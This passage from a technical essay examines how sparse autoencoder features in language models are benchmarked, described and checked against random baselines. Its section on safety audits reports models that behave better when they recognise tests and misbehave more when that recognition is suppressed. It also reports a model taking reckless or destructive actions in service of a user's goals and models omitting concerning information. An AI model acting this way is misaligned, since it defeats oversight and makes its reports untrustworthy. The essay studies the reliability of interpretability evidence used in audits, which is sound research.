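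They then had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority vote. The vote went against CoLA's label 25% of the time. Errors on that scale would greatly limit the AUROC of even an ideal feature. Suppose the two labels are equally common and a fraction $f$ of each is wrong at random. A feature that tracked grammaticality perfectly would order a pair correctly when both labels are right, half the time when one is wrong, and never when both are wrong. Its AUROC would be

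$$(1-f)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2f(1-f) = 1 - f$$

which is 0.75 when $f$ is 0.25. CoLA's classes are not balanced and its errors are unlikely to be random, but the calculation shows how little a score of 0.76 says about the feature when the labels are this unreliable.

However, the feature was far from perfect. Measured against the majority vote, the feature, the original labels, and a logistic regression trained on those labels were about equally accurate. Since the feature did much better than the logistic regression on the disputed sentences, it must have done worse on the others.

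The majority vote can also be wrong. Native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the CoLA labels they checked, so some of the 25% may be the language models' mistakes. A feature from one language model might also agree with other language models because they all learned grammar from similar text. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this agreement is weak convergent evidence because the methods are not very different.

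### Labels that come with something else

Correct labels can be just as misleading. Another task is to tell whether a text was written by a person or by ChatGPT, and the labels are correct because the source of each text is known. One feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, yet it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. Because the test uses the activation at the last token, a punctuation feature was enough to separate the groups. The ordinary logistic regression had learned much the same thing, and responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text.

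A news collection among the 113 tasks had a more extreme problem. It supplied three tasks, each meant to pick out a different topic, but the same feature was the best single feature for all three, with an AUROC of about 0.99 each time. That feature also separated short texts from long ones with an AUROC of 1.00, and Kantamneni and colleagues list it as a feature that classifies by length. To anyone who tested it on only one of the topics, it would have looked like an almost perfect feature for that topic.

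Sometimes the label records a stand-in for the concept readers have in mind. One task, whose name ends in "isobama", uses headlines labelled by whether they appeared during Barack Obama's presidency. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.78, and its automatic description was "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations". The label records a date, and numbers could be a clue to the date, so the result doesn't show that the feature represents Obama. The description might be wrong, though. A feature that picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.99 had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors".

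A stand-in can be harder to notice when it is closer to the labeled concept. One task labels questions by whether they ask about causes, and a feature for questions that begin with "Why?" had an AUROC of 0.95. In that data set, these are nearly the same questions. That doesn't hold elsewhere, since "What led to the fire?" asks about a cause and "Why don't we eat outside?" is usually a suggestion.

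To catch problems like these, a researcher has to suspect a specific alternative to the labeled concept, such as punctuation, length or date, and then find texts where that alternative varies independently of the label.

### Texts of only one kind

A feature may also match the labels only on the kind of text used in the test. In one task, the label marks whether an English passage contains the phrase "living room". The best feature had an AUROC of 0.99, and its description was "references to specific rooms in a house, particularly living rooms and parlors". When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the passages into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages. The feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it was not active on the French one.

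Neither the labels nor punctuation explains that drop. "The English phrase 'living room'" would have been an accurate name for the feature, but the English test could not distinguish that name from the broader one.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether SAE probes do badly on shifted inputs because they include irrelevant features along with the good one. They asked a language model to rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and removed the lowest-ranked ones. This helped on two of the three tasks, but by only 0.02 and 0.05, much less than the original drop. For "living room", the feature ranked last, described as responding to laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French passages. The descriptions were therefore a poor guide to which features would still work on new text.

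### Features that split or have gaps

Labels can be correct, unconfounded and broad, and still group inputs differently from the dictionary's features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using the first letter of each word as an exact label. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed words with their first letters, took the activation at the last word and trained a logistic regression probe for each letter. Then they found the SAE feature that best matched each probe.

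They graded the features by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a feature's activations that are correct) and recall (the share of the letter's words that it catches). The score is high only if both are. None of the SAEs matched the probes. Features in very sparse SAEs tended to be precise but miss many of the letter's words, while those in less sparse SAEs caught most of them but also activated on many other words.

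One reason is *feature splitting*. In one SAE, the letter L had two features, one for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and one for words that begin with a capital "L". Each looks like a poor detector of the letter alone, but together they detect it well. Chanin and colleagues count a split whenever adding one more feature to a sparse probe raises its F1 by more than 0.03. Splitting isn't necessarily a fault, since the label "begins with L" is simply coarser than the SAE's features, and the finer division is more useful for some purposes.

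They called the other reason *feature absorption*, and it is more troubling. A feature in another SAE seemed to detect words that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most of them but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for variants of "short" was active instead. Its direction overlapped only about a fifth as much with the probe's direction, but its score was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount of "begins with S" to the reconstruction. Removing that contribution disrupted the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other feature did.

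The training loss explains why this happens. Let $a_S$ and $a_{short}$ be the directions for "begins with S" and "short", each of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then $a_S + a_{short}$, and there are two ways to reconstruct it exactly:

| | Active features | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | $a_S$ and $a_{short}$, each with a score of 1 | $2\lambda$ |
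| Absorption | One feature with direction $a_S + a_{short}$ and a score of 1 | $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$ |

The second way has a lower sparsity penalty, and it requires the S feature to be inactive on "short". Training similarly favors absorption in designs that keep only the $K$ largest scores, because absorption frees a place for another feature. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in a simple case where one concept always implies another. They also trained a small SAE on artificial data with four concepts. It recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, the feature for the broader concept failed to activate on examples that also contained the narrower one.

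They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. Their measure is conservative, since it counts only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly takes its place. Karvonen and colleagues found much less absorption in Matryoshka SAEs, which train the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same letter task and counts a feature as representing a letter if its F1 is above 0.4, a low threshold that a feature could pass while missing more than half of the letter's words.

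A high benchmark score can hide such gaps. Suppose a feature is zero on every negative example and on 5% of the positive ones. Those 5% tie with the negatives, so the AUROC is 0.95 + 0.05/2, or 0.975. But the missed 5% may all be of one kind. If a "deception" feature behaved like the "begins with S" feature, a more specific feature, perhaps one for insurance fraud, might absorb it, leaving the "deception" feature at zero on every case of insurance fraud.

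### Choosing the best of many thousand features

Sparse probing searches the whole dictionary for the best-matching feature instead of testing one chosen in advance. This search inflates the match in two ways.

The first source of inflation is luck, as with the sentiment feature chosen because it separated twenty reviews. The size of the effect depends mostly on the number of training texts. If scores were random and independent, then with 50 texts of each kind the best of 16,384 features would have an AUROC of about 0.73, and the best of a million about 0.78. With 512 texts of each kind, the best of 16,384 would reach only about 0.57. Testing on new texts removes this inflation.

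Testing on held-out texts from the same collection doesn't rule out confounds. The search picks whichever feature best predicts the labels, so it picks a confound whenever one predicts them better than the concept does. A larger dictionary gives it more features to choose from. If a feature for stilted prose separates AI text from human text with a score of 0.75 and a feature for final punctuation scores 0.82, the search will pick the punctuation feature, and its score will hold up on new texts from that collection.

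*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that one-feature probes did almost as well when parts of the SAE were frozen at their random starting values as when the whole SAE was trained. The paper attributes this to the size of the dictionary. With tens of thousands of features, there will be some that correlate with any given broad grouping of texts, such as news topics or programming languages.

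### If the labels were perfect

Artificial data can eliminate label errors. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* ran sparse probing on 35 SAEs trained on artificial activations, where each label states whether a known concept direction is active. Using 16 features per probe, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single concepts common enough for the dictionary to include. Yet the average match between the learned directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Better dictionaries tended to score higher, so the test is somewhat informative, but accuracy was close to its maximum even when the learned directions were still well short of the true ones.

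Perfect labels would not remove confounds either, since the AI and human texts were confounded even though their labels were correct. The texts would also need balancing, so that the nuisance attribute is equally common in both classes. In the restaurant example, a score of $T + 1.5N$ had an AUROC of 0.99 for praise of the service when good food usually accompanied good service. If food and service vary independently, and each is good half the time, the score misorders a quarter of the pairs and its AUROC drops to 0.75. Balancing therefore exposes heavy contamination, but not the lighter contamination in $T + 0.5N$, which keeps its AUROC of 1.

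SAEBench's spurious correlation removal test addresses confounds more directly. The researchers train a classifier on biographies in which, say, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so that it learns to use gender as well as profession. They set the SAE features most associated with gender to zero and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns on balanced biographies. If the dictionary has separate features for gender and profession, most of that accuracy should return. The idea is sound, but the score is unreliable. In the artificial data, a dictionary made of the true directions scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* recommends against using the test.

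Even with perfect labels and balanced texts, sparse probing would test only half of each feature, because it uses the encoder's scores but not the directions that the decoder attaches to them. When the same audit shuffled the directions of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that the scores no longer went with their own directions, sparse probing accuracy changed only from 0.858 to 0.857.

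## Written descriptions of features and their use in model audits

A benchmark test starts with a concept and looks for a matching feature. Naming usually starts with the feature instead, because nobody has labelled data for everything a dictionary of a million features might contain. A language model reads some texts on which the feature is active and writes a short description of what they share. Public catalogues of features display these descriptions, and AI companies now cite named features in safety reports on new models.

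### How a language model describes a feature

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the process. It has four steps:

1. Run ten million tokens of web text through the model and the SAE, and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, collect 40 short passages that activate it, and mark the tokens responsible.
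3. Ask a language model for a concise description of what the marked passages have in common.
4. Give the description to another language model, the scorer, and see how well it predicts where the feature is active.

One feature was active in phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat". Its description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

There are several ways to do the last step. In *detection*, the scorer reads whole passages and picks out those where the feature should be active. In *fuzzing*, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. In *simulation*, an older test, the scorer predicts a score for every token, which costs at least five times as much. A description that identifies the right word but leaves out the context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, so it helps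 to run both. People's ratings of 81 of the descriptions had a correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing scores and 0.59 with the detection scores.

All three tests assess whether a phrase predicts a feature's activity on text, not what the feature does in the model. Paulo and colleagues found a Gemma feature that activated on passages with no simple property in common, so its detection score was only 0.6, not far above guessing. Yet activating it made the model produce words related to reputation. Conversely, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that features with clear descriptions can have weak or unexpected effects on the output.

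### Testing a description on its own examples

A description written from the 20 passages that activate a feature most strongly will nearly always fit those 20. Testing it on the next 20 is better because it exposes details peculiar to the first set. But those passages also activate the feature strongly, so the test reveals little about weaker activations. The description "Golden Gate Bridge" would have passed such a test, although that feature's weaker activations were often on passages about other landmarks.

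Paulo and colleagues reduced this circularity by sorting each feature's active passages into ten groups by strength. They tested each description on ten passages from every group, plus 100 on which the feature was inactive. Descriptions written only from the strongest passages were short, specific and good at excluding inactive passages, but much less accurate on the weaker groups. Descriptions written from the full range were more accurate on those groups, though some were too vague to be much use. Testing only the strongest passages would have hidden this difference.

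A harder test is to write new texts from the description and see whether they activate the feature. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that responds to the idiom "under one's belt", as in "three wins under her belt". Its automatic description was "belt". This seems to fit natural text, because the passages that activate the feature most strongly all contain that word. But the description fails the harder test, because new sentences about leather belts wouldn't activate the feature.

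Puri and colleagues call this property *clarity* and compute it as

$$\text{clarity} = \lvert\, 2 \times \mathrm{AUROC} - 1 \,\rvert$$

where the AUROC compares the feature's scores on the new texts with its scores on random ones. Zero is chance and 1 is perfect. Public descriptions averaged 0.43 for a Gemma SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.29 for one with about 65,000. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries divide concepts so finely that the right phrase is hard to find. When they improved the prompt and the preparation of the texts, the first figure rose to 0.57, so at least some of the fault lay with the descriptions and not with the features.

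They also measured *purity*, which is high if the strongest activations occur only on passages that fit the description. Many of the neurons they examined in a Llama model had descriptions with high simulation scores but low purity. Such a description can correctly identify one thing the neuron responds to and omit the others.

### Whether a description keeps its score

A description's score should stay roughly the same if someone repeats the test with a different random sample of passages. To check this, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored a few hundred features from two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score and about 0 if a feature's score in one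 run doesn't predict its score in the next.

With a new sample of passages, the intraclass correlation for detection scores was only 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other, and for simulation scores it was slightly below zero in both. The ten features that scored best on detection in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. This instability was not visible in the average scores. In the smaller model, mean detection stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four very different collections of text.

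Detection was robust when van der Ben and colleagues reworded the descriptions, with values of 0.82 and 0.93. Fuzzing scored only 0.24 and 0.27 on the same check, which is a bad sign because rewording a description shouldn't change what it predicts.

An intraclass correlation can also be low because the features are about equally easy to describe, so these figures don't prove that the scoring is mostly noise. Either way, one feature's score on one sample is weak evidence about that feature. This matters more for an audit than for a comparison of SAEs, since an audit may depend on a single feature, such as one labeled "deception".

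### Texts that a feature misses

A description can also score very well while the feature misses most of what the description covers. Suppose a collection has 10,000 passages, 200 of which ask for medical advice. A feature described as "requests for medical advice" is active on 40 of the 10,000:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for medical advice | 38 | 162 |
| Does not | 2 | 9,798 |

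The feature's precision is 38/40, or 95%, but its recall is 38/200, or 19%. In a detection test with 20 active and 20 inactive passages, a scorer that applies the description perfectly would classify about 19 of the active passages correctly. Only 1.6% of inactive passages ask for medical advice, so a sample of 20 will usually contain none. The scorer's expected accuracy is therefore about 97%, even though the feature misses 81% of requests for medical advice.

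Finding the texts that a feature misses requires many texts on which it should be active. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), Tian, Tian and Hu used a language model to write them. For each feature, they gave the model 15 passages that activated it and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's *sensitivity* is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. They left the feature's written description out of the prompt because including it had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They attributed this to the descriptions being too general, which is also a reason to distrust the descriptions.

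Most features had high sensitivity. The average was between 0.92 and 0.94 in Gemma SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. Tian and colleagues looked more closely at 1,347 features from one of the largest SAEs, all with description scores of at least 0.9. About 94% were active on more than half of their new texts, but 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

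The new texts could have been poor examples, so human judges compared some of them with the original passages without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. Real examples got that rating 83% of the time, so the features were failing to activate on texts that should have activated them.

These figures probably make the dictionaries look better than they are. The test excluded rare features and those that needed a longer passage to become active, which removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs. It also measured recall only on texts that resemble the examples. If all 15 examples of a "harmful requests" feature were about explosives, the new texts would be about explosives too, and the feature could have a sensitivity of 1 even if it never responded to a request about poisons.

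### "Reasoning" features that respond to words

Some feature names are wrong because the feature responds to words that usually accompany the concept. Many researchers have looked for "reasoning" features by comparing text in which a model solves a problem step by step with ordinary text, and keeping the features whose activity differs most between the two. But step-by-step text also contains many words like "wait" and "let". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features were responding to the reasoning or to these words.

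The researchers took the 100 features that differed most in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary text. If a feature tracked reasoning, its activation should have changed little. But between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active, counting small effects. In the main results, which cover three of the six models, the activation of between 23% and 66% of the features rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is usually considered a large effect.

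Ma and colleagues ran a second test on up to 20 of the remaining features from each combination in the main results. They used Gemini 3 Pro to hypothesize what each feature responded to and to look for two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that scored above half the feature's previous maximum, and the other was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that kept the argument but scored below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", whether or not any reasoning followed.

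They also suggest why an SAE would capture the words more readily than the reasoning. A cue like "wait" is much the same every time, while the reasoning around it varies widely. Suppose the cue adds 1 to the activation along a single direction, and the reasoning adds a total length of 1 spread across 100 directions, or about 0.1 in each. With a $\lambda$ of 0.3, the sparsity penalty reduces the cue's score to 0.85 but removes most of the reasoning, because 0.1 is below the cut-off of $\lambda/2 = 0.15$. This simplified model explains how an SAE could learn word features instead of reasoning features, but not how often that happens.

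The experiments are good evidence that the usual way of finding "reasoning" features doesn't justify the name, but weaker evidence that no such features exist. Ma and colleagues cut the texts into pieces of 64 tokens, which leaves little room for an argument with several steps. Gemini also had up to ten attempts at each feature, which might be enough to find counterexamples to many accurate names. Running the same test on a "French text" feature would help to check this. And as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, a model could spread its reasoning over many features.

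Strongly active features can stay active when the wording changes slightly, though. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced one word of a text with a synonym and checked which features were still active. About 30% of the most active features dropped out of that set, but the few strongest features, which they tracked individually, stayed active in all five SAEs. Replacements chosen to disrupt the features had a much larger effect. For ordinary text, then, a single strongly active feature is more reliable than a list of all the active features.

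### Named features in safety audits

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so the results could make it look safer than it is. Models sometimes write that they might be in a test, and Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more than earlier models. A model could also detect signs of a test without mentioning them, which is one reason auditors look at features.

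In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, Anthropic found that features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. The features were also active on emails that researchers had written to trick the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed the features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* covers the effects in scenarios designed as traps and in longer audit conversations.

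The conclusion that the model had learned to recognize tests, and behaved better because of it, requires more than decodability. It requires the measurement claim, because the features have to track signs of a test and not something else about the emails, and the representation claim, because the model has to use the features when it decides what to do. Suppressing the features was the right kind of check on the representation claim. It also tested the features' names, because if they had been badly wrong, there would have been no particular reason for talk of being tested to drop, as it did.

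The extra misbehavior is harder to interpret. "Fake or suspicious content" would also be a good name for a feature that responds to scams. Detecting a scam could make a model more careful, so suppressing that feature might make it reckless even if it had never represented its situation as a test. Two comparisons would help separate these explanations, one using real scam emails unrelated to testing and one using tests that contain nothing suspicious. The other name refers to a topic, AI safety, which a text can discuss without being a test.

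Later audits used feature names closer to states of mind. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, lists features such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The auditors used gradient attribution to find important features. This method estimates how much a small change in each feature's score would change the model's output. The result is evidence that a feature matters to what the model does next, but it doesn't test whether the feature's name is accurate.

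Anthropic wrote in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". This is a strong form of the representation claim. A feature like "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" could activate simply because the text describes wrongdoing, as it would for a passage in a novel. To support the word "aware", the feature would have to distinguish actions the model has reason to think are forbidden from identical actions it has permission to take.

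"Deception" features raise the same difficulty. Another Anthropic system card describes monitoring a model's features while investigating cases in which the model left out concerning information. One section is headed "Internal conflation of roleplay with deception", the confusion that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda had warned about.

A misnamed feature wastes only a few minutes if the auditor treats a high score as a reason to read the transcript. The mistake matters more if the score itself is the evidence, because outsiders can't run Claude's features on their own texts and so have little chance to check it. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. Publishing the passages that activate each named feature, along with its failures on new passages, would be a modest step toward such claims.

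The most demanding use is to infer that a model is not deceiving anyone because its "deception" feature is inactive. That inference requires the feature to have high recall for every kind of deception the model might attempt, and a detection score provides almost no evidence of such recall. Sensitivity tests provide more, but only for the kinds of deception already represented in the feature's examples.

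## Comparisons with random labels, random models and random dictionaries

If 60% of patients feel better after taking a new pill and 58% feel better after a sugar pill, that is weak evidence for the new pill. Scores for sparse features need the same comparison. A description's success at predicting a feature's activity means little if descriptions do almost as well on features that came from noise.

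Bayes' rule shows how little. Passing a test multiplies the odds that a feature is genuine by

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{genuine})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{noise})}$$

If 90% of genuine features and 85% of noise features pass a test, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. Someone who began with even odds that a feature is genuine should be only 51% confident after it passes. If only 10% of noise features passed, they should be 90% confident.

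A test of sparse features may involve concept labels, a language model and a dictionary, and researchers have replaced each with a random version.

### Random labels

A flexible probe's accuracy may reflect the probe more than the language model. Coin-flip labels are a poor way to measure this, because no probe can predict them on new texts. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, which use random labels that carry over to new texts.

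Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where a probe sorts each word of a sentence into one of 45 classes, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. A probe can succeed on new sentences only by recognizing each word from its activation and remembering the arbitrary tag. They then defined

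$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

and measured it for several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

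The 1,000-unit network did slightly better than the linear probe on the real tags, but it learned the arbitrary tags nearly as well, so its success is weak evidence that ELMo had learned any grammar. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the same kind of network scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the random ones.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between networks. Linear probes were 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, but their selectivities were 31.4 and 20.6. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on the untrained network relied much more on recognizing individual words.

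A selectivity of 26.0 is not the share of the accuracy that is genuine. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the real task is less arbitrary than the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task, so a probe that only memorized words would do better on the control task than on the real one. Control accuracy also depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the linear probe's control accuracy also differed between layers of ELMo, at 71.2% on the first and 65.2% on the second.

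Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This is reasonable as a claim about decodability but too strong as a claim about measurement. For example, the punctuation feature separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones. Random labels would have no connection with punctuation or authorship, so an authorship probe that read only punctuation would fail the control task and have high selectivity.

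A single sparse feature can't memorize thousands of arbitrary tags, so control tasks are mainly useful for probes that read many features at once. But a researcher who picks the best of 16,384 features may find one that fits the labels by chance. The equivalent check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search.

Measuring separability without training a probe also avoids crediting the model with the probe's abilities. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how many random dimensions of the activations are needed to separate two groups with a flat boundary. They had a model work through nested true-or-false expressions step by step. The answer to each step was easiest to separate just before the model wrote it down, and became easier to separate again when it was needed for a later step. In between, separability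 fell to its usual level while the accuracy of a linear probe stayed high. Chun, Polo and Chung take this as a sign that retrievable information differs from information the model has prepared for use.

### Random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on altered versions of each model:

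- Every weight replaced by random noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in its matrix.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings left in place. These are the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input.
- The model's original weights from before training.
- The trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each input token, so that a word never has the same vector twice. This was the control, and descriptions of its features should be no better than guesses.

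They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe them. They scored the descriptions by fuzzing, in which a scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The randomized versions did worse in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as model size increased.

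The features themselves suggest why. A random network scrambles the vector for "papers", but fairly consistently, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. The published examples from randomized models include features for "trainers", "papers", "small" and "tasks". Another feature was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but its description was "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A description can therefore sound much more abstract than its feature.

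To measure how closely a feature is tied to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues used entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$, then

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, average entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers contain more abstract features. In the randomized versions, it generally stayed lower, and the features didn't become more complex with depth.

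High entropy alone doesn't make a feature abstract. The control's features also had high entropy, with activity scattered over many tokens for no apparent reason. The interesting features have both high entropy and a good description. Heap and colleagues found some of these in the trained model, but in the randomized versions, descriptions tended to get worse as entropy rose.

An average score can easily hide abstract features that only the trained model has. Suppose 90% of the features in both models respond to single tokens and have description scores of 0.90. The other 10% are abstract features scoring 0.85 in the trained model and meaningless features scoring 0.60 in the random model. The averages would be 0.895 and 0.87, and in a sample of 100 features per model, the whole difference would come from about ten.

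### Structure that comes from the text

A defender of SAEs could say that the features found in random models are real. Some words and topics are present in only a few texts, so text has sparse structure before any model processes it. Suppose the input to a network is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists which words or topics are present and $D$ contains their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

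$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions are new but the sparse list $z$ is unchanged, so a dictionary could still recover it. Heap and colleagues made this argument with toy data, and found that a small random network with nonlinear steps can make its output look sparser than its input. They did not determine which effect explains the results for language models.

If this is right, a "papers" feature in a random model may be a good measure of whether the text contains "papers". The measurement claim can still hold, because it is about the text. The representation claim is harder to defend, since a random model has learned nothing about papers and doesn't use the feature to produce sensible output. Comparisons with random models therefore bear most directly on the representation claim, by showing that a good average description score isn't evidence that the model learned anything. Heap and colleagues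 do not conclude, however, that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

Two earlier studies did find a clear difference. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in a one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the features responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. A clear difference in a one-layer model fits the later finding that the gap is wider in small models.

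Bricken and colleagues also argued that a feature's effects on later computation must come from the model. Their SAE was trained on activations from partway through the network, without information about how the rest of the network would use them. Yet a feature that responded to DNA sequences also raised the probability of next tokens such as "AGT" and "GCC". Correlations in the text might explain why the SAE has a DNA feature, but they can't explain why the later weights connect that feature to appropriate predictions.

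In the other study, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. The correct labels are known exactly, because the moves determine the position of every piece. For chess, they used 768 labels of the form "there is a white knight on f3", found the feature with the best F1 score for each label and averaged those scores. In a second test, they predicted whole boards using only features with a precision of at least 95%. Heap and colleagues report that SAEs did considerably better on these games when the model was trained than when its weights were random.

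They suggest that chess differs from language because its useful concepts, such as a knight fork, may be common. Another plausible explanation is that the model has to work out the board from many moves, which a random model has never learned to do. No single token gives the position of every piece, since a knight that moved to f3 may have moved again or been captured. If this explanation is right, concept labels that depend on several parts of a text should separate trained from random language models better than labels that a single word can reveal.

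### Random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and randomizes parts of the SAE. Its researchers trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns as usual.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which means staying within about 37 degrees of it.
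- Frozen encoder: the weights that compute each score stay random. Training can adjust only the threshold at which a feature becomes active and the directions in the decoder.

The restricted SAEs scored close to the ordinary, fully trained SAE. Their best average description score was 0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE, and their best accuracy in one-feature sparse probing was 0.69, against 0.72. On causal editing they scored 0.73, against 0.72. That test replaces some of the features for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the country and success at preserving the language.

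These figures flatter the restricted versions, because no single one achieved all of them. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. The full results for one popular SAE design, averaged over three runs, are more mixed:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
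| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Across two layers of Gemma and one layer of a Llama model, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of one-feature probing, and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Each version had only three runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the versions are equal.

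The small gaps are still a serious reason not to treat the scores as proof of a good dictionary. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test. The fully trained SAE scored 0.221 above that and the SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.192 above it, so training the directions accounts for only about 13% of the fully trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

The editing scores need a similar adjustment. An edit that changed nothing would fail completely at the first goal and succeed completely at the second, for an average of about 0.5. On the later Gemma layer and the Llama model, fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the restricted ones 0.48 to 0.52. Since the fully trained SAEs barely beat making no change, it isn't surprising that a random dictionary can score about as well.

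### How random the frozen features are

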